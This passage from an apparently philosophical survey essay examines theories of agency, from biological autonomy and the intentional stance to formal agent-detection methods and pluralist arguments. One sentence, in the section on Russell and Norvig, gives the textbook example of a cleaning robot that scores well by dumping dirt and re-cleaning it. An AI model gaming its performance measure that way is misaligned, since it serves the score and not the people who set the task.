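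This division of labour gives up much of what made the constitutive theory attractive. A guided missile, like a cheetah, turns left when its target turns left. Fulda denies that the missile is an agent because its goals come from its designers, but its flight path alone does not show where its goals came from. To tell the two apart, one has to ask how each got its goal or how each is organised, and Fulda has removed the second question from the definition. Fulda accepts that the dynamical account draws no strict line between agents and non-agents. If agency is like viscosity, there is also no obvious reason why only living things should have it.

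### The charge that biology does not need the concept

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) call agency a concept without a research programme. They mainly criticise a 2022 proposal by Walsh and the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek, which held that the agency of organisms could fill gaps that gene-focused biology leaves in explanations of development, inheritance and the origin of new traits.

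DiFrisco and Gawne reply that natural selection already explains why organisms pursue goals. Bacteria swim towards sugar because, in the past, bacteria that did so left more descendants. Mechanisms explain how they do it. These include feedback between a cell and its parts, and need not be purely genetic. Once biologists have both explanations, they have nothing left to explain by appealing to agency. Saying that a wound closes because the organism has the goal of healing does not help predict when healing will go wrong. Researchers learn more by studying the signals that control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new tissue.

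They also doubt that behaviour can reveal what an organism's goals are. If a goal is any state that a system reliably reaches despite disturbances, then death is a goal of every animal. They do not see how to test the claim that an organism "as a whole" directs its parts, since an experimenter cannot disturb the whole without disturbing some part. Biologists often find that one part is largely in control, such as the group of neurons that largely controls mammals' daily rhythms.

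DiFrisco and Gawne also discuss the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which switches to digesting lactose when glucose runs low and lactose is available. They think it is more useful to describe this as a genetic switch with two stable states than as a decision. A heated fluid can also switch between stable patterns of flow, and no one considers it an agent. DiFrisco and Gawne suspect that the idea of bacterial agency appeals to people because choosing and having goals are familiar from human psychology.

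These arguments are weaker against Moreno and Mossio's theory, which defines agency as a kind of metabolic organisation and so does not invoke a mysterious power of the whole. DiFrisco and Gawne treat such accounts separately, objecting that the biology would be the same without the word "agency".

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that agency is a phenomenon for biologists to explain, and that critics make a category error when they treat it as an explanation competing with mechanism or natural selection. Biologists could describe the molecular processes of photosynthesis one by one, but nobody concludes that they should drop the concept. Natural selection does not fully explain vision either, since that also requires optics and neuroscience. Similarly, hares evolved to flee from foxes, but this does not explain why a hare turns left at a particular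 moment, or how it weighs its tiredness against the terrain. Ball concedes that some defenders of agency have claimed too much for it.

Sultan also rejects the charge of mysticism. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), she says that agency in her sense arises physically from natural processes, without conscious desire or intention, and that its presence in organisms is a testable hypothesis. Okasha is less convinced, and tells the magazine that "agency" often seems to be "a fancy synonym" for the ability to respond flexibly. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who defends the concept, agrees that what biologists gain by using it is a key question. His colleague Henry Potter thinks researchers should develop measurements of different dimensions of agency. *Is Life Just Different?* is sympathetic to biological agency but says that no theory yet could support a research programme.

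Ball's comparison with photosynthesis is partly fair, but biologists can say what photosynthesising cells have in common and measure how fast they photosynthesise. Until they can do something similar for agency, DiFrisco and Gawne have a good case that experimenters can manage without the concept. This doesn't settle the philosophical question, because bacteria and people could be agents for the same reason even if knowing this never helped anyone design an experiment.

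The theories disagree more deeply about where goals come from. DiFrisco and Gawne trace the goals of mindless organisms to past selection, and Ball also says that evolution introduces goals. Barandiaran and colleagues trace them to the organism's present organisation. The two views differ on a cell that a chemist builds from scratch. The cell has no ancestors and so no history of selection, but if it maintained itself and sought out food, Barandiaran and colleagues would count it as an agent from the start.

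In the breeding season, males of the small Australian marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding, and they die soon afterwards. Males that researchers kept away from females lived longer. DiFrisco and Gawne use the example to argue that only counting offspring can show whether such behaviour is adaptive. The example is also a problem for any theory on which an animal's norms come from its own survival, since the male seems to be trying to mate even though mating kills him. One could reply that mating sustains the species, or that it maintains some pattern within the animal even as the rest of his body fails. But the first reply moves the source of the norm outside the individual, and the second needs an independent way to identify the pattern.

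### From bacteria to people

The theory is meant to explain with one idea why a bacterium, a cheetah and a person are all agents. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces this idea from the first protocells to human autonomy. Barandiaran points out that a whispered word carries only about a billionth of a joule but can set millions of people travelling to another country, while pushing them there would take at least a billion joules. A slight lengthening of the day can likewise set birds migrating. This disproportion is not enough to make something an agent, because a spark in a barrel of gunpowder also releases far more energy than it carries. On this theory, the gunpowder is not an agent because it has no stake in the outcome.

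People, however, have many goals that don't help them survive, and some go on hunger strike. Barandiaran and colleagues anticipate this objection by allowing the processes in their definition to be non-chemical. They suggest that habits, patterns of brain activity and social practices might also form networks that sustain themselves. A hunger striker could then be maintaining a way of life while harming her body. For the same reason, they hold that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* notes that none of the three conditions refers to life, and uses this approach to argue that groups and combinations of people and machines can be autonomous agents.

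This flexibility makes the theory harder to test. If it covers only metabolism, it fits bacteria well but doesn't easily account for the hunger striker. If it covers any self-sustaining pattern, it can account for her, but it must then explain why a fashion or a traffic jam is not an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues have a possible answer, since they require the pattern to regulate its own exchanges with its surroundings, but they acknowledge that researchers have hardly explored forms of autonomy above the level of metabolism.

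Even on the generous reading, an agent must be something that could fall apart and that acts to prevent this. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, conclude that machines are unlikely to meet this standard and that any agency they seem to have belongs to their makers. The requirement also conflicts with Ferrero's view that anyone who weighs reasons is already exercising agency, because it excludes a being that could deliberate and argue but whose existence in no way depended on what it did.

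## Definitions of agency meant to fit any system

Many computer scientists and some philosophers prefer to define an agent by how it responds to its surroundings, whatever it is made of. They do not require it to have anything at stake. On such a definition, a company or a robot can be an agent for the same reason a person is.

### Sensing and acting

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and affecting it through actuators. A person senses with her eyes and ears and acts with her hands and legs. A program senses keystrokes and network packets, and acts by writing files or displaying text. Russell and Norvig describe an agent's behaviour by a function, f: P* → A, where P* is the set of all sequences of inputs it might receive and A is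 the set of its possible actions. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt, and otherwise it moves to the other square.

This definition does not mention goals. Russell and Norvig bring them in only to define a rational agent, which chooses the action it can expect to score best on some performance measure, given what it has sensed and already knows. The designer usually picks the measure. A cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up could score well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again, and it would still be an agent even though it would be useless as a cleaner.

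Almost anything with inputs and outputs fits the definition. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. Russell and Norvig point out that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after sensing "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone understand it. They call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. They were not offering a general theory of agency, so the definition should not be judged as one, but it does not specify when treating a system as an agent is useful.

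### The intentional stance

Dennett thinks it is worth treating a system as an agent when this helps to predict what the system will do. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a system assumes that it is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A person playing against a chess program can often foresee that it will capture an undefended queen, without knowing anything about its code. Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* quotes Dennett's criterion that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system. People, many animals and chess programs meet this criterion, but volcanoes and the solar system don't, because physics predicts them better.

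In an early passage that Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett says that we can determine whether a computer is an intentional system, meaning one whose behavior can be predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, without deciding whether it really has beliefs. Elsewhere he goes further and holds that having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

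Dennett argues that the stance picks out real patterns, even if its usefulness depends on the observer. A being that could calculate the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body would not need to think of her as wanting anything, but he says it would miss one such pattern. She could place the same order by phone, by email or with a nod, and these physical movements have little in common except that they all place the order.

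Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, uses a similar idea to exclude thermostats, which Dennett includes. Different sensory inputs lead an animal to look for food in many different ways, and Bennett doubts that physiology alone would reveal what these activities have in common. Calling them all food-seeking therefore adds some understanding. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so there are no different mechanisms to group together under the word "wants".

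### Beliefs, desires and companies

List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that something is an agent, not as what makes it one. Building on his work with Philip Pettit, he gives three conditions for agency. An agent has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It can also act on its environment to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. List and Pettit's main example is a robot that scans a tabletop for bottles and glasses lying on their sides and sets them upright. These conditions resemble the standard theory of action but omit Davidson's requirement that a believer have a language.

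List argues that companies meet them too. Economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing goals to them, and if we must ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have provisional grounds for thinking it has that property. People believe in electromagnetic fields for the same sort of reason. The argument does not apply to every crowd, because ascribing goals to the pedestrians on a street as a group explains nothing. Even when workers strike together, List thinks only the individual workers are agents.

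List appeals to mathematical results which show that a consistent company's beliefs cannot, in general, be only a summary of its members' beliefs. Suppose three directors agree that they should launch a product if, and only if, it is both safe and profitable. Anna thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is safe but unprofitable, and Carla thinks it is profitable but unsafe. A majority then believes the product is safe and a majority believes it is profitable, but a majority also opposes launching it. The company cannot adopt all three majority views without contradicting itself, so it has to overrule most of its directors on at least one of them.

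Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that the more complex a system's ways of choosing actions are, the more it needs mechanisms to stop one action from undermining another.

List's conditions are only as clear as the notion of a representational state. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms, and the dial sets the temperature at which the strip breaks the circuit. If the strip represents the temperature and the dial encodes a desire, the thermostat meets all three conditions. List suggests that robots with limited capacities, such as floor cleaners, may be better seen as advanced tools than as autonomous agents, but his conditions don't explain why.

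### Directedness without a mind

Martinelli (2023), in *Toward a general model of agency*, objects that requiring mental states, or even a purpose, restricts agency to things that resemble people. He wants a definition that could also cover plants, mobs, institutions, ecosystems and artefacts. He defines agency as "autonomous directedness", where directedness is a weak form of intentionality, the property by which a belief or an intention is about something. He adapts this from John Searle, who distinguished an intention formed before acting from the intention present in the action itself. Martinelli thinks these are two different things, not two descriptions of the same thing. He then distinguishes active, reactive and proactive agency, and considers proactive agency the highest kind and characteristic of human beings.

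Martinelli does not want his definition to cover everything that people describe with an active verb. People say that trees fall, landslides kill and thermostats heat, and he thinks only some such expressions are literally true. But if directedness requires no purpose, a landslide seems to be directed downhill. The word "autonomous" then has to exclude it, which brings back the question of what makes a movement a thing's own. Ferrero had a reason to insist on some kind of purposiveness, because a purposive movement can at least succeed or fail.

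### Comparing two explanations

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's criterion into a calculation. An observer, which could be a computer program, watches a system receive inputs x and produce outputs y. The observer considers two kinds of explanation. A device follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall", while an agent chooses outputs that promote some goal. The observer gives each possible device d and each possible goal u a weight w in advance, so that the weights of the devices add up to 1 and so do those of the goals. It then calculates how probable each kind of explanation makes the observed outputs:

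M(device) = the sum, over all devices d, of w(d) × P(y given x and d)

M(agent) = the sum, over all goals u, of w(u) × P(y given x and u)

To work out the last term, Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes one of the best actions available for its goal, and sometimes takes a worse one at random. If the observer starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

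P(agent given x and y) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

In an invented example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery makes five moves, each in one of four directions, and reaches its charger by the only shortest route. The agent explanation is that it is heading for the charger and makes the best move 90 per cent of the time, which gives the five moves a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The device explanation is that it goes straight ahead and turns right at walls, also with 90 per cent reliability. If this rule predicts only three of the moves correctly, the other two each have a probability of about 0.033, because the remaining 10 per cent is spread over three directions. The device explanation then gives the five moves a probability of 0.9³ × 0.033², or about 0.0008. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the robot is an agent is 0.59 /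 (0.59 + 0.0008), or about 0.999.

Now suppose the observer also considers a second device, whose rules prescribe exactly these five moves and so predict them as well as the agent explanation does. If the observer gives this device 1 per cent of the weight among devices, the probability that the system is an agent falls only to about 0.99, but if it gets half the weight, the probability falls to about 0.67. The answer therefore depends on how much weight the observer gave the device beforehand. Orseau and colleagues suggest favouring simple explanations, for instance by giving a device the weight 2⁻ⁿ if describing it takes n bits. This fits Dennett's examples. A falling stone is easier to describe by Newton's laws than by a desire to reach the ground, and such a desire would not explain why the stone's path is a parabola. For a program that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is much shorter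 than a list of all the numbers in its neural network. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible devices reacted only to their last move and to what was in front of them. When the triangle ran in circles, the observer was almost certain it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the probability that it was a device was about one in a thousand. In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer that allowed for changing goals was practically certain this was an agent, but one that didn't would have favoured the device explanation for the same path.

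The weights become a bigger problem if the observer has unlimited computing power. The devices it considers then include programs that work out what an agent would do and do it, and no amount of evidence can rule these out. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to devices that take a long time to compute. But this could make everything look like an agent, so they also suggest counting each bit of a goal's description twice. These adjustments do not seem to be discoveries about what agents are.

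### Would it have acted differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe might look as if it were trying to stop the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently.

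They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the ground is icy, and one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn this will start going left. It would also change direction if the ice became so slippery that it usually ended up on the side opposite the one it chose.

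To state the test exactly, Kenton and colleagues distinguish a variable, such as the mouse's position on one occasion, from the mechanism that determines how this variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy. In their definition, D is a decision and U is something the agent values for its own sake if two conditions hold:

1. Changing the mechanism of U, while holding the other mechanisms fixed, changes the mechanism of D, even if U no longer affects anything else.

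2. Changing the mechanism of U no longer changes the mechanism of D if D has no effect on anything.

Getting the cheese meets both conditions. The mouse responds to changes in where the cheese tends to be even though nothing further depends on getting it, and it would have no reason to respond if its choices didn't affect where it ended up. The mouse's position fails the first condition, because the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. It therefore values being in the right square only as a means of getting the cheese. Decisions and valued outcomes linked in this way belong to the same agent.

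A thermostat turns on the heater when the room is cold. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder, and would never change its rule. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat on its own is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the machine would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat to switch the machine on when the room was warm, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of many programs that engineers train by rewarding good results. The finished program usually keeps its policy whatever its actions now do, but training in a different world would have given it a different policy. They think this shows that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made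 them.

The same reasoning has an awkward result for some animals. Russell and Norvig describe a sphex wasp that drags a caterpillar to her burrow, checks inside, and then comes out to pull the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches away during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even if this happens dozens of times. In this routine, she fails the test just as the thermostat does. Evolution would presumably have produced another routine if caterpillars had regularly moved, but including evolution only makes the wasp comparable to the thermostat together with its designers. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that the wasp has something the thermostat lacks, because she has to keep herself alive.

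People pass more easily, since one can tell them that their actions will have different effects. Kenton and colleagues also prove that a series of experiments can correctly identify all the decisions and goals in a system. But the proof holds only if agents respond optimally to every change, and people don't. The proof also excludes some cases with more than one agent. If a person and a robot helper share a goal, the procedure treats them as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error.

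### Agency relative to a frame

The results of these experiments depend on which variables the experimenter includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is one of several unavoidable choices. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four, and claim that a system meets each one only relative to some independent commitment. They call the set of four commitments a reference frame.

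One has to decide where the agent ends. When a person uses a stick, it may make sense to count the stick as part of the agent, depending on what the person is doing with it. In a learning program, an engineer could draw the boundary around the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the best policy can depend on where the boundary is. One also has to choose the variables for judging whether the system is the source of its actions, the choice Kenton and colleagues noticed.

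One must also choose which goals count, because almost any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A goal that gives every outcome zero value fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Finally, one must decide what counts as adapting. A program with a fixed rule is adaptive if adapting means responding differently to different inputs, but not if it means changing the response to the same input.

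Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and conclude that a system can have agency only relative to a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames for later work.

The choices do not all support this conclusion. Drawing a boundary may only be a way of choosing which thing to talk about. A woman with a stick weighs more than the woman alone, but nobody infers that weight is relative to a frame. Abel and colleagues anticipate a reply like this and say their case does not rest on boundaries alone. But choosing a standard of adaptation looks like choosing between two meanings of "adaptive", each of which gives a definite answer. And although a system's behaviour may fit many goals, changing its circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, or looking inside it could provide evidence for one of them. Barandiaran and colleagues would add that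 a bacterium makes its own boundary and has its own needs, whichever frame an observer picks. Abel and colleagues do show that inputs and outputs alone will not settle whether something is an agent, but it doesn't follow that whatever else settles it is arbitrary.

### One theory or a template

Even if agency is relative to a frame, there could be a single theory of it. A passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to the train but moving relative to the platform. Physicists still have one theory of motion, because they can convert speeds from one frame to another and know which facts are the same in both, such as how fast two trains are approaching each other. Abel and colleagues give no comparable rule for agency, so even if we know that a thermostat is an agent in one frame, we can't work out whether it is an agent in another.

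Without such a rule, people have to choose a frame to suit their purposes. An engineer investigating an accident might include a robot's designers, while someone deciding whether to repair or replace the robot might leave them out. Each would have a criterion of agency suited to their own purpose, and the definition would be a template for producing such criteria. The template would help two people who disagree find out which commitment they don't share, but it would not state what makes anything an agent.

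Orseau and colleagues' formula is harder to classify because it can be read in two ways. It could be a theory of what makes something an agent for a particular observer. Two observers who use different weights could then disagree about whether the triangle that changed direction is an agent, and both be right. The theory would be general, but it would be about when an observer should describe something as an agent. Alternatively, one could look for the correct weights. The formula would then measure the evidence that something is an agent, and one would still need a theory of what an agent is.

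Kenton and colleagues have the best claim to a general theory. They say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables, because a model may omit a goal that exists "in reality", and the procedure then labels the causes of that goal as goals instead. This sounds like a mistake that a fuller model would correct, rather than an equally good way to describe the system. The level of detail is a more serious complication. They discuss a program with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of the program contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, and they accept both as accurate. This need not be a contradiction, since a company and its directors might all be agents, but it means that the number of agents in a system depends on the level of detail chosen.

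### Too many agents

Critics also complain that these definitions are too broad. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) argues that the word has become almost useless in AI, and notes that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings found no universally accepted definition in 1995. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls its own working definition very weak because it allows any agent to have any goal.

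A definition can admit a surprising number of agents without admitting everything. The view that thermostats are agents is unusual, but so is Alvarez and Hyman's view that acid is one. If a definition lets an observer ascribe any goal to anything, however, it excludes nothing, and calling something an agent conveys no information about it. Russell and Norvig's definition comes close to this when read as a theory. The two formal definitions do better. Orseau and colleagues can exclude the falling stone because describing it by a goal is needlessly complicated, and Kenton and colleagues can exclude the rock in the pipe because it would never adapt.

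The usual reply to the remaining cases is that agency comes in degrees, so a thermostat has a little and a person has a lot. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends asking how much it helps to treat AI systems as agents, instead of debating whether they will be agents. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, look for a middle position between counting every interacting system as an agent and counting very few. They propose that agents model their environment, and that agents with more complex models are more complex agents.

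This reply makes the thermostat less of a problem, but it requires a scale of agency, which the formal definitions do not automatically provide. Orseau and colleagues' probability measures how confident an observer should be that something is an agent, not how much agency it has. An observer could be 99.9 per cent sure that a mouse and a chess champion are both agents, and could become surer about the mouse just by watching it for longer. Kenton and colleagues' test is more promising, because one could count the kinds of change a system would adapt to. A mouse that adjusts to moved cheese but not to slippery ice would then have less agency than one that adjusts to both. Somebody would still have to decide which changes to count and how much each one matters.

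If a rock has no agency, a theory that measures agency on a scale should also explain why. If the rock has a tiny amount, the triviality objection returns. It is unclear whether one scale would be enough. Wooldridge and Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency, which includes autonomy and taking the initiative, from a stronger one that adds concepts such as belief and obligation. A system can gain autonomy without acquiring obligations, so the stronger notion is not just a larger amount of the weaker one. Similarly, a company can pursue one goal for decades but takes weeks to react, while a fly reacts in a fraction of a second but does not plan. Ranking the two by agency would require weighing persistence against speed. Leonard Dung prefers to assess systems separately on several dimensions instead.

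## The case that no general theory of agency exists

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin doubted that "doing an action" refers to one sort of thing. He thought philosophers use the phrase as a stand-in for almost any verb with a person as its subject, much as people use "thing" for almost any noun. This makes it easy to assume that winning a war and sneezing must be basically alike, since both are actions.

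Austin also complained about philosophers who start with a simple example, like shoving a stone, and use it as a model for everything else people do, even when "the model is really distorting the facts" (quoted in Mosdell 2012, *Representing Ourselves as Rational Agents*). Raising an arm and flipping a switch are similarly simple examples.

The warning is sensible, but it doesn't show that actions have nothing in common. The word "animal" can also stand in for many nouns, from "dog" to "sponge", and zoologists have found many features that animals share. Anti-essentialists need a stronger argument to rule out a general theory of agency.

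### Exceptions to every rule

Elijah Millgram offers two arguments against a general theory of agency in *Pluralism about Action* (2010). He thinks "action" is a family resemblance concept, like "game", and that the same is true of "agent", which he calls "the other side of the conceptual coin". As Walden reconstructs the first argument, its main evidence is that every interesting claim about all actions has exceptions. This includes the constitutivists' claims about what agents must aim at, but also much more modest claims, such as that any action can be divided into smaller actions. Candace Vogler, who thinks nearly all actions are series of steps towards an end, allows that blinking may have no smaller actions as parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She adds that almost any action we care about is more complex than that.

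Mosdell, whose dissertation Millgram supervised, looks for exceptions to Anscombe's claim that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. He argues that painters and poets often express an emotion without knowing what they are doing until they have done it. Similarly, someone learning to ski can't yet tell how leaning or shifting her weight contributes to skiing, so she has to make the movements before she understands them. Mosdell thinks she is still acting intelligently and on purpose, and that she gradually builds a general skill out of particular attempts, much as people reach a general belief from particular observations.

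A follower of Anscombe could answer that the learner knows she is learning to ski and the painter knows she is painting, because people can know what they are doing under one description and not under another. This reply saves Anscombe's claim but weakens it, because the learner's knowledge no longer extends to the movements she is making.

Another way to deal with an exception is to call it defective, as one might say that a three-legged dog is no objection to the claim that dogs have four legs. In *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2026) argues that negative assumptions about disability are so common that they may distort philosophers' views of human agency and hide the possibility that some disabled ways of acting are excellent. A philosopher who sets aside an unusual agent as defective may therefore be ignoring evidence about agency.

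### Theories of action as programming styles

Millgram's second argument starts from the observation that rival theories of action describe different ways of controlling a process. In Bratman's theory, for example, plans do much of the controlling. Programmers also organise control in different ways, and these have changed over time. Building programs from self-contained modules became established practice only after something of a revolution. Modular programs were an achievement, and nobody thinks they revealed what programs had been all along.

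Millgram thinks the same is true of well-organised action. He says it would be crazy for computer scientists to argue about which programming style is metaphysically necessary, and he considers it equally unpromising for philosophers to argue about which control structure is essential to action. He thinks philosophers should instead ask which structures people could design and what the benefits would be. Walden adds that someone who thought all programs must by their nature be written in the programming language COBOL would be wrong and would also misunderstand what sort of thing a program is.

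The comparison with programming goes further than the comparison with games, which, if Wittgenstein was right, merely happen to have no feature in common. If agency is like programming, it was a mistake to expect it to have a fixed nature.

But the comparison also suggests how a general theory could survive. In 1936, more than twenty years before COBOL existed, Alan Turing described an idealised machine that can carry out any computation a program in any of today's languages can. His account doesn't mention programming styles, and no new style has made it obsolete. Kelley's theory is similar because it treats planning as only one way something can control its own movements. Millgram himself describes all the rival designs as control structures for action, which suggests that they have at least this much in common.

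He could reply that "control" in this broad sense means too little to be interesting. This is a good reply to constitutivists, who want to derive norms from the nature of agency. But a theory of agency could be informative without implying how anyone should live, just as Turing's account of computation is informative without implying what style programmers should use.

### Serial hyperspecializers

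Millgram also has a more specific reason, based on a comparison with other species, to doubt that human agents have a fixed nature. Weedy species spread through many environments without fitting any of them very well, while specialised species fit one environment closely but are fragile. A designer might want to combine these advantages by making a species that spreads widely because its members can specialise.

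One way to do this would be to make what Millgram calls Piltdown Man, after the fossil hoax. At birth, a Piltdown Man identifies his surroundings, picks a suitable way of life from a stock of existing ones, and follows it until he dies. He might be a fisherman on the coast or a yak herder in the mountains. But something like natural selection has to build up the stock, so he can only live in places that change slowly.

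Real people can switch to a new way of life when the old one stops working, and can invent one that did not exist before. Millgram calls them serial hyperspecializers. His examples include a comics inker, a helicopter gunner and a professor of French who specialises in eighteenth-century poetry. Each specialism has its own standards for what to believe and what to do, and outsiders may be unable to understand them. In extreme cases, Millgram says, specialists become "logical aliens" to one another.

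If people were like Piltdown Man, they would use practical reasoning only to work out how to achieve the ends they started with. A serial hyperspecializer also has to decide which ends and standards to adopt.

Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, uses this idea to argue that human agency is segmented, against the common view that agents are, or at least ought to be, unified. A unified person's goals and judgements form a single consistent pattern that governs what she does. Philosophers usually contrast her with a fragmented person, whose life is in disorder, and this makes unity seem compulsory. But suppose a soldier becomes a nurse and gradually comes to judge everything by different standards. She may be well organised in both careers, even if no single set of standards applies throughout her life.

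Millgram chooses Bratman's theory as the best version of the common view. On this theory, a person's policies about what to treat as a reason determine where she stands. It is then hard to see how she could discover that those policies were thoroughly wrong and properly face up to it, since any decision to replace them would have to come from something other than the policies themselves.

Millgram also doubts that a person's policies always express that person's own standpoint. At some universities, a professor who is sure that a student cheated must treat the student as innocent while the honour board considers the case. She follows the policy in what she says and does, but she is only pretending to believe the student is innocent. Millgram suspects that personal policies are often a bit like this, because people adopt them to settle questions that their values leave open.

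These are objections to theories that require one set of policies or principles to run through an agent's life. A theory that requires only some unity at any given time could accept segmented agents. Bratman's theory, as Millgram acknowledges, is only a model. Millgram's stated aim is a "corrected conception of agency". That aim is compatible with pluralism if the conception is only of human agency, but it isn't an argument that agency in general has no nature.

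### No single answer to what actions are

In *What are Actions?*, Zardai (2016) argues that the title question has no single correct answer. One reason is that "action" can mean either what someone does or her doing of it. If Mary makes a cocktail at a party, making one may be a great idea even though she does it clumsily. What she does, making a cocktail, is a type of action that other people do too, whereas her doing of it happens once, in a particular place.

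Zardai also argues that doings do not all belong to one metaphysical category. When Monica comes up with a good excuse, she exercises her imagination but need not cause anything further, so he thinks her doing is an event and not the causing of something. When Barry demolishes a house, he presses a button, the explosives shatter the frame and the walls come down. Zardai counts this whole sequence as Barry's doing and calls it a process. In his view, philosophers who say that all actions are events, or that all are processes, describe some actions well but generalise too far. One of the philosophers he criticises is Davidson, who held that people never do more than move their bodies and that "the rest is up to nature".

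In a later article, *Agents in Movement*, Zardai considers a woman called Sylvia who raises her arms. On the standard theory, her action is the rising of her arms, if it has the right mental causes. Others identify the action with a mental event of trying, which causes her arms to rise, or with the relation between Sylvia and the rising that she causes. Zardai objects that all these views divide her movement into a cause and an effect. He borrows an example from Rowland Stout, who points out that when the sea washes away a sandcastle, the castle's collapse is part of the washing away, not a later effect of it. Zardai concludes that Sylvia's action is the activation of her ability to move.

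Even if all this is right, there could still be a general theory of agency. A book, an evening out and a kidney belong to different categories, but each is a gift if somebody gives it. In the same way, an event and a process could both be doings because an agent is exercising its capacities in them. Zardai in fact says that every doing involves capacities that belong to the agent as a whole, though he doesn't give a detailed account of them because agency is not his topic. A general theory would have to start with such an account. Frankfurt faced much the same problem when he tried to distinguish guidance by a person from guidance by the mechanism that adjusts her pupils.

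### One person, several accounts

Mosdell thinks that even one person's reasons may be too varied for a single account. He compares three theories of how people's desires and aims give them reasons to act. Michael Smith's theory is roughly that people should do what they would want to do if fully rational. Velleman emphasises acting in ways that make sense given what one actually wants, and Bratman emphasises plans and policies.

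In one of Mosdell's examples, a student who has long planned to become a lawyer realises after much soul-searching that he really wants to be an artist, and leaves for New York. Velleman can explain why this is reasonable, but leaving goes against the student's plans, and a fully rational adviser might well have told him to finish his degree.

In another example, the son of an alcoholic has a lifelong policy of not drinking. His colleagues invite him to a bar. He wants to go, and going would help his career because his boss will be there, but he refuses, explaining that he has a policy against alcohol. Bratman's theory seems to explain this case best. It also explains why someone might cook an unpleasant stuffing every Thanksgiving just because her family always has.

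Mosdell thinks we need all three theories to understand ourselves, although they sometimes recommend incompatible actions. He considers combining them by treating the other two as policies that a person could adopt within Bratman's theory, but he doubts this would work. Bratman's policies are supposed to keep a person's conduct steady over time, and acting on a newly discovered desire can mean abandoning the life she has planned.

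He therefore suggests that the three are models, not complete theories. Unlike true theories, good models can be inconsistent with each other, because each gets some features right by distorting others. He compares them to the maps in an atlas and to physicists' calculations of light intensity around the edge of a razor blade. The philosopher Mark Wilson has shown that "light intensity" looks like a single quantity here, though physicists patch together results from different functions for different regions. *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action* makes a similar case about the standard theory. Scientific models of decision-making don't contain one obvious thing to call an intention, and there are several ways to match the word to the processes they describe.

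The razor blade example can also count against the argument. Physicists combine separate calculations because the full calculation is too complicated to be worth doing, and nobody concludes from this that light has no common nature. Likewise, people might need several models of human reasons only because human beings are complicated.

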